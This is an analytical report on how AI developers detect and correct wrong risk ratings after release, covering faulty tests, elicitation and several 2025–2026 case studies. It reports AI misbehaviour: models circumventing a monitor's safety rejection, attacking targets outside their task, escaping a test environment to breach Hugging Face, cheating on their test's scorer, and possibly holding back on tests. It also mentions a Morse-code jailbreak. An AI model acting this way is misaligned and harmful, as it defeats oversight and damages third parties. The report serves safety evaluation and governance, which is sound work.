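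These shortcuts are reasonable for a small update, but they carry over any mistake in the July evidence. If the July self-improvement tests were faulty, the ratings of both versions would be in doubt. General training can also improve cyber skills unintentionally, so anyone disputing GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber rating needs to know which checkpoint produced each score.

Even knowing which checkpoint testers used does not fully establish what they measured. Before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, SecureBio tested several variants that shared one checkpoint but had different safeguards. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), four variants scored between about 59% and 62% on a virology test. These scores exclude refused questions, so they measure the model's knowledge only on the questions it answered.

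The variants differed far more in how often they refused. On one set of hazardous requests, the variant without biological safeguards refused none, and the variants with full production safeguards refused all of them. A variant with only the external biology filters switched off refused 2.1%. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant, also without the filters, that refused 100%. A result labeled "GPT-6.2 Astra, filters off" could therefore come from either the original or the updated variant.

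Outside testers also depend on the developer to tell them how a test version relates to the product. SecureBio had access to several checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the main results in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* come from the one OpenAI had identified as the representative launch candidate. In another assessment, SecureBio labelled its results by checkpoint number, as in "Pre-Release Checkpoint 2", which helps later readers trace a score if the developer keeps the same numbering.

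A usable test record lists the checkpoint, safeguards, harness, tools, reasoning effort, time and token limits, number of attempts, and versions of the tasks and grader.

### Splitting the rise between the test and the model

In the invented 80-task example, the original model scored 36 tasks (45%) with the faulty checkers and 43 (54%) with the repaired ones. Suppose the developer has updated the model since release, and the current version scores 40 (50%) with the faulty checkers and 49 (61%) with the repaired ones.

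| | Old test | Corrected test | Effect of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45% | 54% | +9 points |
| Served version | 50% | 61% | +11 points |
| Effect of the update | +5 points | +7 points | +16 points for both changes |

The developer originally published 45%, and the current figure is 61%. There are two ways to split the 16-point rise:

- If the reviewer corrects the test before updating the model, 9 points come from the test (45% to 54%) and 7 from the model (54% to 61%).
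- If the reviewer updates the model before correcting the test, 5 points come from the model (45% to 50%) and 11 from the test (50% to 61%).

The order matters because the faulty checkers hid part of the update's effect. Suppose the update let the model solve four more of the 68 sound tasks and two more of the 12 with faulty checkers. The old test would count only the four. The other two count only once the developer has both updated the model and repaired the checkers. They are therefore attributed to the model update if the test is corrected first, and to the test correction if the model is updated first.

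The reviewer should report both splits, because neither is the only correct one. A developer that reported only one could choose the split that made its testing error look smaller (9 points) or the one that made its update look less significant (5 points). Averaging the splits attributes 10 points to the test and 6 to the model, but hides that some of the rise depended on both changes.

The rating depends more on the individual scores than on the split. The original model's score of 54% shows that it was already above the 50% threshold at release, and the served version would have reached the threshold even on the old test. Under the developer's rule, either the new test or the update alone would have raised the rating, so the developer could not truthfully blame the higher rating on the update.

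Chance affects the comparison between versions more than it affects the correction, because the correction only re-marks the original's stored answers, while the comparison needs new answers from the served version. Suppose the served version solves six tasks that the original failed and fails none that the original solved. Two equally capable versions would produce a split this uneven, in either direction, only about 3% of the time. If the served version gained ten tasks and lost four, the net gain would still be six, but equally capable versions would produce a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time. The reviewer should therefore report gains and losses separately.

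The original version is also worth rerunning on the old test, even though its score is already on record. If it now scored 50% instead of 45%, the served version's 50% would no longer be evidence of an improvement. A newer harness, a longer time limit or chance might explain the rise from 45% to 50%. All four scores in the table need the same harness, computing budget and safeguards, or the effects of differences in these will look like effects of the test or the model.

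### Using anchor models

Engineers often look for faulty tasks among one model's failures, so their repairs may favour that model. Running comparable older models as anchors on both versions of the test can reveal this. If the correction raises the first model's score by nine points but doesn't change the anchors' scores, the reviewer should check whether the new checkers accept only the first model's style of answer.

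When OpenAI slightly revised some of its tests of how models respond to restrictions, it reran an older model on them. One test checks whether a model tries to get around a second model's decision to reject an action as unsafe. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) originally reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5% of runs. On the revised test, the figure was 7.3%. In another test, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked a planted target outside its assigned task in 55.4% of runs on the original version and 59.6% on the revised one.

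These tests measure behaviour rather than capability, but they show why an anchor needs a score far enough from both 0% and 100% to move in either direction. GPT-6 Astra made no such attempts on either version, so its results could not show whether the revision had made the behaviour easier to provoke.

The rise in GPT-5.6 Sol's figures may not come entirely from the revision. OpenAI warns that results vary somewhat between runs and that comparison figures for older models may come from later versions of those models. An anchor has to be a fixed, stored checkpoint, because a product name can refer to a new version a month later.

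Repairing a flawed test can raise a stronger model's score more than a weaker one's, so the reviewer also can't simply subtract an anchor's rise from that of the model under review. If 15% of the tasks reject every correct answer, repairing them adds about 3 points to the score of a model that can solve 20% of all tasks, but about 9 points if the model can solve 60%. It is therefore best to use several anchors, including at least one of about the same ability as the original.

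People's scores can serve a similar purpose. In 2025, OpenAI compared ChatGPT agent with an average human score of 40% on 350 virology questions. In the August 2026 card, OpenAI again used 350 virology questions, but the experts averaged 22.1%, and an answer earned credit only if it selected every correct statement and no incorrect ones. A different scoring rule or group of experts is a more plausible explanation for the lower average than a large decline in virologists' knowledge. A different scoring rule would also affect comparisons between models' scores in the two cards.

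### Comparing with other tests of the same capability

Anchors show how the correction affected one test. The reviewer needs tests with different tasks, authors, graders and harnesses to find out whether the model has changed more generally. The table gives the usual signs of each cause and the main exceptions.

| Cause | Usual sign | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the test | Correcting it moves many models on the same tasks, while their scores on unrelated tests stay the same | The error may affect one model only, for example if the harness breaks its tool calls. A fault in a shared grader can move several tests at once |
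| Change in the model | The served version differs from the original across different tests | An update aimed at one skill may show on one test only, as may training on that test's questions |
| Better elicitation | The stored original also improves when testers use the new method | The method may work only with the updated version |
| Change in safeguards | Refusals change, while scores on answered questions stay similar | The model may refuse mostly hard questions, so excluding them can raise its score |

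A new model can also improve on some tests and decline on others. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra on two versions of SecureBio's virology test. It also improved modestly on questions about human pathogens, but did worse on molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge. Because the two are different models, these mixed results do not rule out a real change.

Outside testers reached different conclusions about the same model. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz notes that Sequitur Research found large improvements in biology, while SecureBio found both gains and losses. In cybersecurity, Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised some of the biology tests and held back. That could explain the weaker results, but so could differences in the tasks or in the configurations the testers used. The organisations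 could check for these differences directly by running the same variant on one another's tests.

A test result that differs from the others is a good place to look for a fault. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol passed OpenAI's indicative thresholds for the High level on three of four biology tests, though it passed one of them only when OpenAI counted refusals as successes. On the fourth, a set of 108 open-ended questions about laboratory protocols, it scored 44%, well below the 54% threshold. The much older o3 originally scored about the same, but contaminated answers had inflated its score. The protocol questions may test something that models still do badly, or the marking may be too strict. Experts could check by re-marking a sample of the answers.

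Pass-or-fail results can change even when the model's ability does not. In OpenAI's simulated-network cyber tests, a model passes if at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.5 Thinking passed one scenario about evading a firewall, but GPT-5.4 Thinking, released between them, and the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol failed it. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would pass such a test 56% of the time and fail it 44% of the time. The alternating results are therefore weak evidence that ability changed between models. The number of successful attempts would be much more informative.

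### A capability that was there at release

A test can have sound tasks and correct scoring and still understate a model's capabilities because nobody has yet found the best way to use the model. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews methods for improving a model after its initial training, including better prompts, access to tools, harnesses that divide up a task, ways of choosing among several answers, and further training on selected data.

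Davidson and colleagues compared the methods by how much extra initial training would have produced the same improvement. If a model trained with computing power *C* performs as well with the new method as a model trained with *C*′ does without it, then:

compute-equivalent gain = *C*′ / *C*

Toolformer, for example, was a small model taught to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. It outperformed GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computing power to train. The gain on those tests was therefore equivalent to using more than 20 times as much computing power in training. Teaching the model to use the tools took only about 0.1% as much computing power as its original training.

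Most of the methods Davidson and colleagues reviewed had gains above 5 on at least some tests. They took the figures from other people's experiments and had little confidence in any single estimate. A gain on one test also did not mean that the model had improved as much in general. But the methods' low cost matters for risk ratings, because many people who could never train a leading model could afford to improve one.

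The choice of harness also has a large effect on newer models' scores on some tasks. It changed GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 points. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a configuration of GPT-6.2 Astra for lawyers scores higher than the standard one on a benchmark of legal work. But on SecureBio's test of specialised biological knowledge, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 68% both with and without the Codex harness. A harness that helps a model plan and keep track of long tasks may add little when the model only has to answer a question.

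OpenAI acknowledges this uncertainty in the August card. It tested the models at maximum reasoning effort to get an upper bound on their capabilities, but it also described the results as a lower bound, as it had for earlier models. Both descriptions can be true if the upper bound covers only the settings OpenAI tried.

To check whether the original model already had a capability, testers should run the stored copy with the new harness. Suppose the original in the invented example scores 54% on the corrected test with its old harness and 63% with a new one. The weights and tasks are the same in both runs, so apart from chance, the extra nine points come from better elicitation. With a threshold of 60%, the original rating would have been too low even after the developer corrected the checkers. If the original had stayed at 54% and only the served version had improved with the new harness,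 the gain would have depended on the update.

The earlier rating was too low even if nobody could have known about the better method at the time. Whether the developer should have found it is a separate question. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses whether developers put as much effort into elicitation as a potential attacker might. By that standard, a developer that used a simple harness when better ones were freely available tested poorly. If a powerful new tool came out a year later, the developer may still have tested well.

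New tools can make it harder to tell what the model could do at release. Testing with a harness that organises the model's own work shows what the model can do. But if the harness also calls a newer and more capable model, the result measures both models together, a combination nobody could have used when the original came out. To separate their contributions, testers would have to run the newer model alone and the original without it.

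Davidson and colleagues suggest allowing for later improvements with a safety buffer, so that protective measures apply before a model reaches the level considered dangerous. With a threshold of 60% and a ten-point buffer, the developer would apply the stricter safeguards from 50%. That would have covered the nine-point gain in the invented example, but not a gain as large as GPT-6 Astra's on ARC-AGI-3. A larger buffer allows for larger gains, but it also restricts more models that would never have become dangerous.

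### What has changed around the model

A model can become riskier while its capability scores stay the same. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a deployed system may gain new tools or responsibilities that make its earlier evaluation incomplete. On 29 September 2026, for example, OpenAI added an appendix to GPT-6 Astra's card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. Tests of GPT-6 Astra in short sessions would give little evidence of what such an agent could do over several days. The agent therefore needs new tests, even if the old ones were sound.

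A larger computing budget can have a similar effect. The August update gave Plus and Pro users a slider to choose how much effort GPT-5.6 Sol puts into an answer. OpenAI had already tested capabilities at the maximum setting, so the slider alone would not outdate those results. If a developer had tested only at a lower setting, offering a higher one could take the product beyond what its rating covered.

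The reviewer should test safeguards separately from capability. After OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited set of organisations, SecureBio found that it refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refused over 90%. The lower refusal rate means that more of what GPT-5.6 Sol knew might reach someone who should not have it, but it does not show that the model knew more biology than the others.

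People may also discover a weakness that was there from the start. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions when users wrote in Morse code. Researchers discovered this only after the system's release. The discovery revealed a gap in the safeguards but did not show that the model had learned anything new. Publicity about such a gap can still increase the risk, because more people learn how to exploit it.

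Reports of actual misuse are the most direct evidence of harm, but they can rise for several reasons. Suppose a developer detects 100 cases one month and 200 the next. Attempts may have doubled because the number of users doubled, or a new monitor may be catching 40% of cases instead of 20%. The developer can check whether the monitor explains the rise by running it on a sample of the earlier conversations, much as it would run an anchor model on a corrected test. A low count is weak evidence of safety if the monitor misses most cases or skilled users hide what they are doing.

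### When the original or its records are missing

Without the original checkpoint, a developer can still regrade any answers it stored, but it cannot find out how that checkpoint would have done on tasks that changed when the test was corrected.

If the developer kept only the marks for each task, it knows that 12 of them came from faulty checkers but not which of those answers were correct. In the invented example, the developer would still have the pre-repair range of 42.5% to 57.5%. Anchor models could narrow it. If anchors of similar ability gained 8 to 10 points from the repair, the original model probably scored about 53% to 55%. The developer should present this as an estimate based on other models.

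The served version cannot replace the missing original in this comparison. It scores 50% on the old test, and the original's recorded score was 45%, but the developer can no longer tell how much of the difference came from the update and how much from a change in the harness or other settings.

If the original version can no longer be tested, no one can determine whether a capability found later was already there at release. Suppose the served version scores 70% with a new harness. The original might have done nearly as well with that harness, or the score might have depended on the update. Anchor models help much less here than when tasks are faulty, because a harness can suit one model and not another. Reviewers could therefore reasonably disagree about how long users have had access to the capability.

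If the checkpoint survives but the logs do not, testers can still measure what the original model can do, but they may not be able to explain its first score. A low score could have come from refusals, a broken tool or a short time limit, and the logs could have shown which. If the developer has also deleted its records of real use, it may be impossible to find out whether anyone exploited the capability before the correction.

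Outside reviewers face many of these limits even when the developer has kept everything. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared published reports with the standard proposed by McCaslin and colleagues. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for the laboratory-protocol test, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form biology questions. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best-documented evaluation met 5 of 19. Readers often cannot repeat a test from the details in such reports. SecureBio's principles for assessing models commit it to saying publicly when it had too little access to assess some aspect of a model's capability or safety, so readers at least know which conclusions the test could not support.

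## Published ratings and results that changed after release

Four cases from 2025 and 2026 resemble the revision of a risk rating after release, but none is a documented example of a developer changing a rating because it found a wrong test score. The press reported one lower rating with no reason given, and outside experts argued for a higher rating that the developer did not adopt.

### GPT-5 and the reported downgrade

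OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 as several models under one name. A router sends most questions to a fast model, gpt-5-main, and harder problems to gpt-5-thinking, which is slower and reasons at length. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) treats gpt-5-thinking as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, as OpenAI had done with ChatGPT agent three weeks earlier.

In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had lowered GPT-5's risk rating in autumn 2025. According to The Decoder's summary of the article, *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes and some got step-by-step...*, OpenAI had internally flagged the model as high-risk that summer because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. OpenAI lowered the rating although employees kept finding problematic answers after release. The Decoder gives no reason for the decision.

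A second summary, Assodigitale's *Inchiesta*, describes the starting point differently. According to this Italian article, which retells the Journal's report, OpenAI judged GPT-5 to be close to High, and some employees thought it had already crossed the threshold. The difference affects how much evidence a downgrade would need. A developer can properly end a precaution once new tests rule out that the model has reached the threshold, but if its own staff believe the model has crossed it, the developer also has to explain why they are wrong.

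The published rating applied to gpt-5-thinking, not to everything called GPT-5, so it is also unclear whether OpenAI lowered that model's rating or gave a lower rating to a later version. Either way, the lower rating would have ended the requirement for misuse protections, because OpenAI no longer had a "medium" level. Anyone judging the downgrade would need to know whether OpenAI kept those protections.

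The public documents do not reflect the change. The full card still had the precautionary wording in May 2026, months after the reported downgrade. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that logs changes to companies' published documents, compared the 21 and 30 July 2026 versions of OpenAI's short web page about the card and found that only the list of related articles had changed. In September, it again found the biology wording unchanged. This does not contradict the Journal, because OpenAI may regard a system card as a record of its decision at launch, but readers who look up GPT-5's rating there will still find High.

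According to *Report Says ‘Hundreds’ of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026), OpenAI told the Journal that it designs its models to refuse harmful requests, evaluates them before release, and can identify and disrupt attempts to obtain harmful biological information. The reply, as Pearl relays it, also does not address whether OpenAI lowered the rating, or why.

Nothing in this coverage points to a faulty test, though that is one possible explanation. OpenAI could also have obtained new evidence from experts or an uplift trial, interpreted the threshold more strictly, or rated a different version. Better safeguards would be a poor explanation, because at OpenAI they do not lower a model's capability level. GPT-5 did come with a new kind of safety training, which OpenAI calls safe-completions, that teaches the model to keep its answer within safety limits instead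 of simply complying or refusing. OpenAI found that the remaining failures were less severe, but that finding is about the model's answers to users rather than its knowledge.

The Decoder also relays a report that executives told staff the models should not say "no" too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. That concern might explain a wish for looser safeguards, but the report is not evidence that it led to the lower rating.

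The reported misuse is also relevant to the rating, though less directly than it may seem. Hundreds of users reportedly asked ChatGPT about biological weapons and poisons from summer 2025 onwards, and some received step-by-step instructions. Pearl reports that experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of them "deadly accurate". But OpenAI told the Journal that most of the requests concerned poisons, and many poisonings would cause far fewer than the thousands of casualties in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Accurate instructions may also repeat information that people could have found with a search engine in 2021, and providing such information would not count towards a High rating.

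On the other hand, employees said that even high school biology students could follow some of the instructions. This bears on OpenAI's stated doubt in August 2025 about whether the model could meaningfully help a novice. The users also got the answers with the product's safeguards on, so a version without safeguards could presumably have helped at least as much. ChatGPT receives about 2.5 billion requests a day, according to an OpenAI figure cited by Assodigitale, so these users are a tiny share of the total. That is relevant to how often harm might occur, but not to what the model can do.

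If the Journal's account is accurate, the evidence that emerged after release was a reason to keep the precaution. OpenAI would have needed a strong contrary finding to justify removing it, and the coverage describes none.

### GPT-5.6 Sol after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High in cybersecurity in June 2026. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a closed test environment and into Hugging Face. For the Fortune article *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, Nolan (2026) asked outside experts whether the models had reached the Critical level.

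Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, said that "a plain reading" of OpenAI's Critical threshold suggested the models had met it. He pointed out that they had worked independently over a weekend and used several previously unknown flaws. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode AI, thought the "internally deployed model" appeared to meet the criteria. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the incident did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain much more about how the threshold worked.

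The answer mattered because, under its framework, OpenAI would have to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards and security controls.

One of two ways for a model to reach Critical in cybersecurity is to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems without human help. Johnson acknowledged that the incident might not meet this description, because it was unclear whether the flaws were severe enough. OpenAI might require, for example, a flaw that gives deep control of a computer's operating system. It is also unclear whether the incident involved "many" systems or "critical" ones, since Hugging Face is a single company that hosts AI models.

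A model can also meet the threshold by planning and carrying out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. This description does not require flaws of every severity or many targets, so it is the stronger basis for the experts' claim. However, the threshold does not define its terms precisely enough to settle whether Hugging Face was a hardened target or whether the attack was novel in the sense OpenAI intended.

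Even if the incident met one of the descriptions, it would not show that GPT-5.6 Sol could have done the same alone. The unreleased model was more capable and may have done the hardest work, and Calvin's remark about an internally deployed model may refer only to that model. To rate GPT-5.6 Sol on this evidence, a reviewer would have to use the logs to determine which model took each important step, then test GPT-5.6 Sol on its own.

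The number of agents (copies of a model acting on their own) also matters. METR, which investigated the incident, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Suppose each agent had a 0.1% chance of finding a decisive step. A test with 16 attempts would reveal that ability only 1.6% of the time, but 700 independent agents would have about a 50% chance of at least one success. These agents were not independent, because they exchanged messages, and one agent's discovery could help all the others. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol failed OpenAI's simulated firewall scenario in all 16 attempts, which is compatible with the July attack because the test did not measure what hundreds of cooperating agents could do.

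OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about the Critical level. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and said the company was conducting a review with outside advisers, overseen by its Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI promised a technical report after the review.

In the card for the August update, OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol at High in cybersecurity. It then rated GPT-6 Astra Critical on 1 September, based on evidence that included full control of a hardened operating system, which is close to the access Johnson had mentioned. This suggests that OpenAI was reading the Critical threshold strictly when it rated Sol, but that is an inference from a different model.

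The incident may have been more clearly relevant to another requirement. In February 2026, experts had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards against the model itself acting deceptively or against its developers' intentions. OpenAI replied that its framework required these safeguards only when a model had both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy.

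Nolan notes that the models in the July incident reportedly operated independently for days. Johnson therefore asked where the additional safeguards were. His argument is stronger than the case for a Critical rating, because days of independent work are much closer to the condition for those safeguards than one breach is to the "many" hardened critical systems in the Critical definition. A model can therefore need stricter safeguards even if its risk rating stays at High.

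### Anthropic's revised assessments

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk that misaligned models would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". It cited greater uncertainty after incidents in its cyber evaluations, in which models had reached the internet through a misconfigured test environment.

"Low" here is Anthropic's estimate of how likely a catastrophe is, given its precautions, whereas OpenAI's High describes what a model can do. Anthropic could therefore raise its rating without finding that any model had gained an ability or that any test score was wrong.

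Greater uncertainty can raise a risk even if the most likely estimate stays the same. Suppose a developer puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000. After an incident, it still thinks this is probably right but sees a 10% chance that the true figure is 1 in 100. The overall probability is then:

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00109

That is about 11 times the original estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the developer was badly wrong. These numbers are invented, and Anthropic has not published probabilities for its labels. But the calculation shows why a developer can reasonably raise a rating because it has become less sure, without waiting for proof that its earlier estimate was mistaken.

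The August report also revised an earlier verdict, in this case after the discovery of a gap in Anthropic's biological filters, which had worked less well than Anthropic believed. The risk had been higher since the gap opened, even before anyone noticed it. Closing the gap reduces future risk, but the earlier verdict was still wrong for the period when the filters were incomplete.

At OpenAI, a similar gap would leave a model's capability level unchanged but undermine the argument that the safeguards were sufficient for release. The same failure could therefore raise one company's headline rating and leave the other's unchanged.

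### Real evidence from a misconfigured test

Both the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's incidents began in test environments that failed to contain the models. A developer should discard the score from such a test, but not everything else that happened in it. The model did not face the task that the testers had designed, and it may have obtained answers or help from outside, so its score is not comparable with other models' scores.

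The model's actions against real systems are still evidence. If it broke into a company's network, the misconfiguration explains how it could reach the network but not how it got in. A real target also avoids the common objection that the simulated systems in cyber tests are unrealistically easy. The reviewer still has to check whether the target was well defended, whether the model came across a password or another shortcut, and whether a person helped. If the attack required real skill, it is a valid success and can show a capability.

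The same incident is weaker evidence of what the model is inclined to do. The model may have attacked a real company because it believed it was still inside an exercise and that the company was part of the task. It would be much more worrying if the model knew the target was real and continued anyway. The transcripts may help to show which happened. The harm to the company is the same either way, so a mistaken belief does not remove the risk.

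Nolan reported in July that the models in the Hugging Face attack had been trying to steal the answers to their test. After investigating, METR thought the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's scorer worked. Both explanations fit the cheating METR had seen from GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The cheating then looked mostly like a problem for measuring the model's time horizon. After July, it was also relevant to how the model might behave with access to more than its test files.

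Incidents like these reveal the most about the developer's own controls. If a company discovers that a test environment it believed was isolated was not, it should doubt its other environments until it has checked them, particularly those with the same supplier or configuration. The misjudgement that led OpenAI to leave its unreleased model unmonitored could also affect its decisions about other models, even if all its capability scores are correct.

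To estimate how often a model would repeat an incident, testers have to count all the runs in which it had a similar opportunity, including those in which it did nothing wrong. Three escapes in 100 test runs would suggest a far more common problem than three in 100,000, and a developer that rarely checks its logs may miss most escapes. Once they have this count, testers can repeat the situation in an environment they have confirmed is isolated.

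### New figures on GPT-6 Astra's launch page

The last case concerns published results rather than a rating. After launching GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI changed some figures on the model's launch page. One change raised a cyber score for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, at a reasoning level that was not on sale, from 5.5% to 11.5%.

The corrected figure more than doubles GPT-5.6 Sol's score, so a newer model's advantage over it looks smaller. If the newer model scored 46% on the same test, it would look more than eight times as successful as GPT-5.6 Sol under the original figure, but four times as successful under the corrected one. The gap in percentage points would shrink much less, from 40.5 to 34.5. Ratios are very sensitive to small changes when the baseline is low, as in Anthropic's uplift trial, where one participant's mark could have moved the result across a limit.

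Customers need scores from settings they can use, but a reviewer checking a risk rating needs the model's strongest result. A developer that publishes only one score on a launch page should therefore state the reasoning level next to it.

Readers cannot tell from the two numbers alone why OpenAI made the change. It may have corrected a mistake, repeated the test or replaced a result from one reasoning level with one from another. If more reasoning accounts for the difference, the higher score reflects better elicitation of the same model on the same tasks.

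Neither model's rating is known to have changed as a result. GPT-5.6 Sol was already rated High, so the new score would matter only if it brought the model close to Critical. Astra's Critical rating is based on its own results, which a better score for an older model does not weaken.

### The cases compared

| Case | First published | What changed | Stated reason | What remains unclear | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
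| GPT-5, biology | Precautionary High, August 2025 | OpenAI reportedly lowered the rating in autumn 2025; the wording on its card page stayed the same | None in the coverage by The Decoder or Pearl | Which version the change covered, what evidence supported it, and whether safeguards changed | Unknown; no evidence of a faulty test |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cybersecurity | High, June 2026 | Experts argued after the July attack that the models involved may have reached Critical; the rating was still High in August | OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the threshold | What GPT-5.6 Sol could have done without the unreleased model | New evidence, but no change of rating |
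| Anthropic, misaligned models | "Very low" risk | "Low" risk, August 2026 | Greater uncertainty after incidents in cyber evaluations | How far the incidents reflect the models' inclinations and how far the faulty set-up | New evidence from misconfigured tests |
| Anthropic, biological filters | An earlier verdict that relied on the filters | Anthropic revised the verdict, August 2026 | A gap in the filters | Whether anyone obtained dangerous help without detection | Safeguards |
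| GPT-6 Astra's launch page | 5.5% cyber score for GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.5%, at a reasoning level not on sale; no known change of rating | Not established | Whether OpenAI corrected a mistake or used a different setting | Reported result, possibly elicitation |

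## Correcting a rating after release

Finance, unlike AI, has a well-documented example of how correcting a faulty rating can go wrong. The credit rating agency Moody's found a mistake in its software after investors had relied on the ratings it produced.

### Moody's coding error

In 2006, Moody's built a computer model to rate constant proportion debt obligations, a new type of note that offered high fixed returns from leveraged bets on corporate debt. Moody's used it to rate the notes of twelve issuers that year. In January 2007, an analyst in New York investigated why an investment bank's model gave different results and found a coding error in Moody's model. The US securities regulator, the SEC (2010), later reported that the error had raised the model's output for eleven of the twelve issuers by 1.5 to 3.5 notches, or steps on the rating scale. The affected notes had a combined face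 value of just under $1 billion.

Moody's corrected the code on 12 February but did not change the ratings. On 27 April, the committee responsible for the ratings voted against downgrading the notes. The notes were doing well, so the members saw no way to justify a downgrade without announcing the error. They also considered the damage to Moody's reputation, the effect on investors and their wish not to prove a competitor's criticism right. Moody's own written principles prohibited them from considering such effects.

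The committee began downgrading in January 2008. It cited market conditions and did not mention the error. The Financial Times made the error public in May, and Moody's then investigated and dismissed three managers.

Article 8 of the EU's Regulation 1060/2009 now requires a credit rating agency that becomes aware of an error to notify the regulator and all affected rated entities immediately. If the error affects ratings, the agency must also publish it. The agency must correct its method, place the affected ratings under observation, review them within six months and re-rate where necessary.

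ESMA's guidance *Article 8(7)* (2023) counts coding mistakes, wrong inputs and the use of the wrong model version as errors. Agencies must give notice whenever an error triggers a review, even if the rating turns out to be right, and they cannot wait until they announce the new rating. They must do so "immediately", which means as soon as they can explain the impact, so some delay is allowed. Even so, under these rules Moody's would have had to finish its review by about August 2007, five months before it began downgrading.

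The comparison with AI has limits. Credit agencies can check their methods against past defaults, and Article 8 requires them to do so. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes, so a rating can be wrong for years without any event that reveals it. AI developers also rate their own products, which gives them a more direct interest in the result than Moody's had when it rated other companies' debt. However, a developer that still controls its model can respond to a mistake by adding safeguards for every user at once, while Moody's could change only the rating on a note.

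Publicizing a correction is also riskier for an AI developer than for a credit agency, because news that a model is more capable in virology than its developer thought may attract people who want to misuse it. The developer therefore has a better reason to strengthen its safeguards before it publishes the details.

### Recording the error and preserving the evidence

A developer that suspects an error in an AI model's rating could follow these steps:

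1. Log the suspected error.
2. Preserve the checkpoint, transcripts and code.
3. Set a provisional rating.
4. Re-score the stored answers or run the test again.
5. Have people outside the original team check the result.
6. Decide on the rating.
7. Change the safeguards.
8. Publish a correction.
9. Review later models that relied on the faulty result.

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026, sets out a process for a related problem: unexpected or concerning behaviour by the company's models. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), any employee can flag a suspected case. OpenAI aims to report cases publicly within six business days if they are ready for disclosure, or within 12 if they need a minor investigation. Complex cases take longer, but OpenAI may issue an early notice. Employees who want a case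 disclosed but are overruled can appeal to senior leadership.

Fixed deadlines address a habit that OpenAI acknowledged. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes the company as saying that it had often waited to combine several incidents in one report, or had added them to the system card for a new model. A developer could also set fixed deadlines for handling faulty tests. It should also let employees appeal ratings. At OpenAI, where senior leadership makes the final decision on ratings, appeals should go to the board's safety committee.

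The log entry should name the test, its version and every rating that relied on it. Someone should write the entry before anyone works out how the correction would affect the rating, because people may be tempted to dismiss an inconvenient error as minor. A weak suspicion is enough for an internal entry. It is sensible to follow ESMA's standard for outsiders and notify them when the error is serious enough to require a review of the rating.

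The developer should then suspend routine deletion of the relevant files and make any repairs on a copy. It also has to decide how securely to store the old checkpoint. Until the review is over, it should give any version that rarely refuses the protection that the higher rating would require.

### Setting a provisional rating

While the review is under way, the developer has to weigh the harm of a rating that is too low against the cost of one that is too high. It should keep or adopt the higher rating as long as:

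*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Here *p* is the chance that the higher rating is right, *H* is the harm of under-protection if it is right, and *C* is the cost of over-protection if it is wrong. The two sides are equal when:

*p* = *C* / (*H* + *C*) = 1 / (1 + *H*/*C*)

If the harm is 50 times the cost, the break-even chance is 1/51, or about 2%.

| Harm compared with cost | Break-even chance |
|---|---|
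| Equal | 50% |
| 5 times | 17% |
| 10 times | 9% |
| 50 times | 2% |
| 500 times | 0.2% |

In the invented 80-task example, the original score of 45% implied about a 19% chance that the model's true success rate was at least 50%. Suppose the higher rating is right when the true rate is at least 50%. The rule then already favoured the higher rating at release if under-protection would do more than about 4.3 times as much harm as over-protection. After the correction, the chance was about 75%, so the rule would favour the higher rating even if over-protection did twice as much harm as under-protection.

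*H* should include only harm that the extra safeguards would prevent. If people have already downloaded the model's weights, new filters on the developer's service will not stop them from using their copies. If a rival's unrestricted model offers the same help, stricter safeguards prevent less harm. *C* should include delayed research and lost access as well as the developer's lost revenue.

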